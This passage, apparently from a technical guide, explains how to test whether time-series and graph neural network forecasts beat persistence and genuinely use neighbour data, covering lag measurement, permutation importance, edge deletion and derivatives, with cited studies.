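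Regressing c on g instead shows whether the predicted changes are the right size. The slope is 1 if they are and below 1 if they are too large. In the earlier Clark–West example, this slope is 0.3, the factor we had to multiply the model's predicted changes by.

Measurement noise can make the first slope misleadingly high. Suppose the true level never changes and each reading adds independent noise. A model that always forecasts the true level has only learned to ignore noise, but its slope is 0.5 because both g and c contain the noise in the last reading.

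### Forecasts that lag behind the observations

On a plot, persistence forecasts look like the observed series shifted to the right by the length of the horizon. To measure such a lag:

1. Line up each forecast with its target time.
2. Move the whole forecast series earlier by 0, 1, 2, … steps and recalculate the correlation or R² each time.
3. Take the shift with the best match as the lag. A lag equal to the horizon means that the forecasts follow the last observed value.

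Hydrologists have found this lag in neural networks that forecast river flow. De Vos and Rientjes trained small networks on hourly rainfall and past flow for the River Geer in Belgium (*Constraints of artificial neural networks for rainfall-runoff modelling*, 2005). The one-hour-ahead forecasts had a high R² of 0.963, but their squared error was only 12 per cent lower than persistence's, and they lagged by the full hour.

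They then replaced the recent flow readings with slower-moving measures of how wet the catchment was: average flow over eight days, average rainfall over 20 days, and an estimate of soil moisture. The table gives averages over ten training runs, with the lag rounded to the nearest hour. Skill compares the model's squared error with that of persistence.

| Inputs | R², 1 hour | Skill | Lag | R², 6 hours | Skill | Lag |
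|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall only | 0.513 | −1,068% | 0 | 0.491 | −26% | 0 |
| Rainfall and recent flow | 0.963 | 12% | 1 | 0.791 | 48% | 2 |
| Rainfall and wetness measures | 0.656 | −724% | 0 | 0.688 | 23% | 0 |
| All of these | 0.964 | 13% | 1 | 0.806 | 52% | 1 |

Without recent flow as an input, the lag disappeared, but the one-hour forecasts became far worse than persistence. De Vos and Rientjes attribute the lag to the strong autocorrelation of hourly flow, which leads the network to rely mostly on the last reading and too little on rainfall. For six-hour forecasts, adding the wetness measures to the recent flow reduced the error and the lag. Networks trained on daily data had no consistent lag, and their squared error one day ahead was 78 per cent lower than that of persistence.

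Even the best possible forecast can lag. In the autoregression with φ = 0.98, the best twelve-step forecast of the distance from the mean is a fixed multiple of the last observed distance, so it lags by all twelve steps. A shorter lag requires information about what comes next, such as how much rain has fallen but not yet reached the river. In the earlier example of a sensor that repeats its neighbour's readings three steps later, a model that used the neighbour would lag by nine steps instead of twelve.

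Laperre, Amaya and Lapenta (2020), in *Dynamic Time Warping as a New Evaluation for Dst Forecast*, found a similar lag in forecasts of geomagnetic storms. They trained an LSTM to predict the Dst index, an hourly measure of disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, from its past values and solar wind measurements. The LSTM's RMSE was 17 to 21 per cent lower than persistence's at horizons of one to six hours. But when they plotted three storms, the five-hour forecasts showed the sudden onset about five hours late.

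Some of the LSTM's advantage at one hour may come from a fault in the baseline. The paper reports a mean error of 2.2 nanoteslas for persistence at that horizon, although persistence's errors should almost cancel out over a long record. Without this bias, persistence's RMSE would be about 4.2 nanoteslas instead of 4.7, and the LSTM's advantage would fall from 21 to 11 per cent.

A single shift can't show whether the lag varies over time. Laperre and colleagues therefore used dynamic time warping, which matches two series point by point and allows the shift to vary. They let each forecast match only observations between when it was made and its target time, then counted how often each shift occurred. For persistence, the shift equalled the horizon in 99.7 per cent of matches at one hour and 98.4 per cent at five hours, as expected.

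### Scoring jumps and turns separately

A model can forecast every very strong storm late and still have a low RMSE, because RMSE averages over all hours and such storms are rare. Of the roughly 140,000 hourly records that Laperre and colleagues collected for 2001 to 2016, only 100 have a Dst value below −200 nanoteslas, the level of a very strong storm.

To look at these moments separately:

1. Mark the forecasts for which the observed change exceeds a fixed size, and those where the series reverses direction.
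2. Compare the model's error with persistence's on each group and on all the other forecasts.
3. Mark the forecasts for which the model predicted a large change, and count how many of those changes occurred.

The third step guards against rewarding false alarms. Suppose a series jumps by 10 units in 5 per cent of time steps and otherwise stays the same. A model that always predicts a jump has no error on the jumps, where persistence is off by 10. Over all time steps, its mean absolute error is 9.5, compared with 0.5 for persistence.

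We can also select the moments using only what was known when the model made the forecast. For traffic, we could take every time when traffic has just slowed sharply at an upstream sensor but not at the target sensor. Persistence will miss any slowdown that follows at the target, and a model that uses the upstream sensor should do better. This selection doesn't favour exaggerated forecasts, because it also includes the cases where no slowdown followed.

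### Replacing the neighbours' readings

The most direct test of whether a model uses its neighbours is to give it false readings from them:

1. Record the model's forecast for a node on a test window.
2. Keep the node's own readings and replace all the other nodes' readings with those from a different, randomly chosen time. Use the same replacement time for all of them, so that they remain consistent with one another.
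3. Run the model again, and record how much the forecast and its error change. Repeat for many nodes and times.

If altering the other nodes' inputs changes no forecast, the model doesn't use those nodes. Any change shows that it does use them, but the rise in error can greatly exaggerate their value.

The earlier example of two correlated nodes, each with a variance of 1, shows how large the exaggeration can be. The best forecast there weights the node's own last value by 0.88 and its neighbour's by 0.10, and has a squared error of 0.0484. Replacing the neighbour's value with an unrelated one changes the forecast by 0.10 times the difference between the two values. That difference has a variance of 2, so the squared error rises by 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, to 0.0684.

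| Change to the model or its inputs | Squared error | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0484 | |
| Neighbour's value from an unrelated time | 0.0684 | 41% |
| Neighbour's value set to its mean | 0.0584 | 21% |
| Artificial neighbour value with the usual correlation | 0.0504 | 4% |
| Model retrained without the neighbour | 0.0494 | 2% |

A model retrained without the neighbour does almost as well as the original, although the swap suggests that the neighbour is very important. Retraining raises the weight on the node's own value from 0.88 to 0.975, which makes up for most of what the neighbour contributed. In the swap, the weights stay fixed, so the model gives the false reading the same weight as a true one.

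### Inputs unlike the training data

The swap also creates combinations that are rare or absent in the training data. If the values are normally distributed, the two nodes differ by more than one standard deviation in about one in 640 readings before the swap and in almost half of them after it. On a road, a sensor could report free-flowing traffic while the neighbours on either side of it report a standstill.

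Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, identify this as a major reason why tests that rely on shuffling inputs are misleading. They simulated an outcome that depended on ten inputs, two of which were strongly correlated, and trained random forests and neural networks on 2,000 observations. Shuffling made the two correlated inputs look more important than three others with the same effect on the outcome. The correlated inputs often ranked above an input whose effect was 20 per cent larger. With linear models, the test ranked the inputs correctly.

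In a second simulation, one of two correlated inputs had no effect on the outcome. A random forest learned this where it had data, but its predictions depended on the irrelevant input in regions without data. Shuffling moved many points into those regions and made that input seem to matter. Neural networks' predictions there also varied widely from one trained network to the next. A GNN could therefore do much worse with false neighbour readings even if the true readings didn't improve its forecasts.

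In the two-node example, the model is linear and remains correct for any combination of inputs, so the entire 41 per cent increase comes from the false value and the fixed weights. In a neural network, errors on unfamiliar inputs can add to this increase.

A better replacement keeps the usual correlation between the node and its neighbour:

1. Predict the neighbour's reading from the node's own readings and the time of day.
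2. Shuffle the errors of these predictions across times.
3. Add the shuffled errors to the predictions, and use the results as artificial neighbour readings.

In the two-node example, replacing the neighbour's reading with the artificial one raises the squared error by only 4 per cent. This is twice the increase from retraining the model without the neighbour, because the artificial reading removes the neighbour's extra information and also adds noise of the same size. Hooker and Mentch proved that this factor of two holds for all linear models, so halving the increase gives the neighbour's true contribution in those models, but there is no such rule for neural networks.

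Shuffled errors can still produce impossible values, such as a negative speed. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. They first convert each input to a normal distribution according to its rank, then create the artificial values and convert them back, so these values always stay within the observed range. If the converted inputs are jointly normal, the artificial data follow exactly the same distribution as the real data. Traffic data near a jam may not meet this condition, since readings from two sensors can be closely related in a queue and almost unrelated on an empty road.

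A simpler compromise replaces the neighbours' readings with those from the same time of the week in a different week. This keeps the daily and weekly cycles but removes that day's events. Unusual combinations of readings can still occur when only one of the two weeks had a jam.

### Deleting edges

Instead of changing the readings, we can change the graph:

1. Delete a random share of the edges, such as 10, 30 or 50 per cent, and recalculate any scaling of the adjacency matrix.
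2. Run the trained model on the unchanged readings and record its error.
3. Repeat with several random choices of edges, and finish by deleting all of them.

In the two-node example, deleting every edge has the same effect as setting the neighbour's value to its mean, so the error rises by 21 per cent. In a merged layer, deletion also changes the weight on the node's own value, so the later layers receive inputs unlike those in training, even though the sensor readings are real.

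Bohra and Vijay ran a test of this kind on ST-GFM. They deleted up to half of the road graph's edges and averaged the results over all their trained models and three random choices of edges. The table shows how much the mean absolute error of the 60-minute forecasts increased.

| Edges deleted | METR-LA | PEMS-BAY |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 1.4% | 3.1% |

ST-GFM clearly uses the road graph, but its forecasts get only slightly worse when half of that graph is missing. This doesn't mean neighbouring sensors are unimportant, because ST-GFM combines the road graph with a learned one, which has a weight of 0.45 and was left intact during the test. Every sensor could therefore still receive data from all the others.

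Deleting only some of the edges also changes the input little when neighbours behave alike. If a sensor has eight neighbours with a correlation of 0.8 between each pair, the average over any four of them has a correlation of 0.985 with the average over all eight. Even if a model relied heavily on that average, its predictions would hardly change. Deleting every road edge and switching off the learned graph would be a much stronger test.

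Bohra and Vijay also added random noise to the combined graph, which raised the average error by no more than about 0.2 per cent. But even the largest amount of noise changed the graph's matrix less than deleting 5 per cent of the road edges did. In a separate comparison on METR-LA, they added noise to the road graph alone, and the error rose by 0.36 per cent for ST-GFM and 0.18 per cent for a small version of Graph WaveNet. They caution that the two models process the graph differently, so the figures don't show which one depends on it more.

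ST-GFM was not retrained with an empty graph, so we don't know how much the edges contribute to its accuracy. Deleting edges also doesn't show what would happen if a sensor failed, because a failure would remove the sensor's readings as well as its edges.

### Measuring derivatives

A derivative measures how much a forecast changes when one input changes slightly. Because the change is small, the inputs stay close to real data. The test works as follows:

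1. Choose a node, a horizon and a test window.
2. Calculate the derivative of the forecast with respect to every input reading at every node. The software that trains neural networks can do this in a single backward pass.
3. Multiply each derivative by the standard deviation of its input and square the result.
4. Add up the squares separately for the node's own readings, its direct neighbours and more distant nodes, then average over many windows.

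The derivative of a persistence forecast is 1 with respect to the node's last reading and 0 with respect to every other input, so this test can also detect copying. In the two-node example, the derivatives are 0.88 and 0.10, and their squares are 0.774 and 0.010. Squaring prevents positive and negative derivatives from cancelling across windows.

Derivatives are also a good way to check an empty-graph control. Every derivative of one node's forecast with respect to another node's inputs should be exactly zero. If any is nonzero, data are still passing between nodes.

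However, a derivative doesn't measure how much an input improves the forecast. The derivative for a neighbour with a weight of 0.10 is the same whether or not the two nodes are correlated, but using that neighbour reduces the squared error about ten times as much if they are uncorrelated as it does in the two-node example.

Derivatives can also miss important effects. If a model changes its forecast only when a neighbour's speed falls below 30 miles per hour, the derivative is zero at both 50 and 20. Hooker and Mentch point out that a derivative-based test will show little or no effect if no observation lies close to such a threshold, even though the forecasts on either side differ widely. Borgonovo and colleagues propose a related measure that moves each input across a small interval around its observed value and squares the average slope. It can detect a threshold within that interval while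 keeping inputs close to the data.

### Networks that use an irrelevant graph

A network may use a graph even when this makes its predictions worse. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, on tasks that assign a label to a whole graph. Their networks could ignore the graph because they had separate weights for a node's own features and for the sum of its neighbours' features.

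In one artificial task, the correct label depended only on the sum of all the nodes' features. Each graph had 20 nodes and random links unrelated to the label. A network trained with these links was right 94.5 per cent of the time, while the same network trained on graphs without links reached 97.5 per cent. The links gave the network more ways to fit chance patterns in the training data.

Results on real data were mixed. On Enzymes, a set of protein structures, a standard GNN given the graphs was 58.2 per cent accurate, compared with 64.2 per cent for a model that ignored them. On Proteins, the figures were 73.1 and 74.1 per cent, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The model without graphs scored higher on six of the 11 datasets. The GNN scored higher on the other five, which included both large molecular datasets.

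Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also compared the size of the weights on a node's neighbours with the size of those on its own features in the artificial task. The neighbour weights were larger overall for every type of graph except the empty one. The networks trained on regular graphs, in which every node has the same number of links, were the most accurate, but their accuracy did not come from giving the neighbours little weight.

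In a regular graph with r links per node, summing the neighbours' features over all nodes counts each node exactly r times. The neighbour term is therefore r times the sum of the nodes' own features. A simple linear GNN trained by gradient descent learns neighbour weights r times as large as its own-feature weights. With five links per node, 25/26 of the output, or 96 per cent, comes through the neighbour term, although the network could make the same predictions without it. Large neighbour weights therefore show that a model uses the graph, but not that the graph improves its predictions.

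Errors can appear when the graph changes. In a star graph, one central node is linked to all the others. A linear GNN trained on graphs with five links per node would count the centre of a 20-node star 16 times as heavily as any other node, although the correct label weights all nodes equally. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues proved that such a network can be wrong at least a quarter of the time on a new type of graph, even after training on unlimited data. In their experiment, accuracy was 100 per cent on other regular graphs and on graphs with random links, but 75.9 per cent on stars.

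The proof covers simple linear networks that classify whole graphs, so it doesn't directly apply to traffic forecasting. But it shows that a model can score well in tests on one graph and still depend on that graph in a way that does harm when the graph changes. Testing a traffic model on the same road network it was trained on would not reveal this weakness.

A helpful graph can also look useless because the network uses it badly. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues added marked links between nodes that had few, which made the number of links per node more even. On every dataset, this raised the accuracy of all four GNNs they tested. On Proteins, the standard GNN's accuracy rose from 73.1 to 75.5 per cent. The model without graphs reached 74.1 per cent, so the original links probably contained useful information.

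*Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning* (2024) identifies real-world benchmarks that an ordinary neural network can't solve without the graph's links. On those benchmarks, a GNN that ignores its graph should do clearly worse than one that uses it well.
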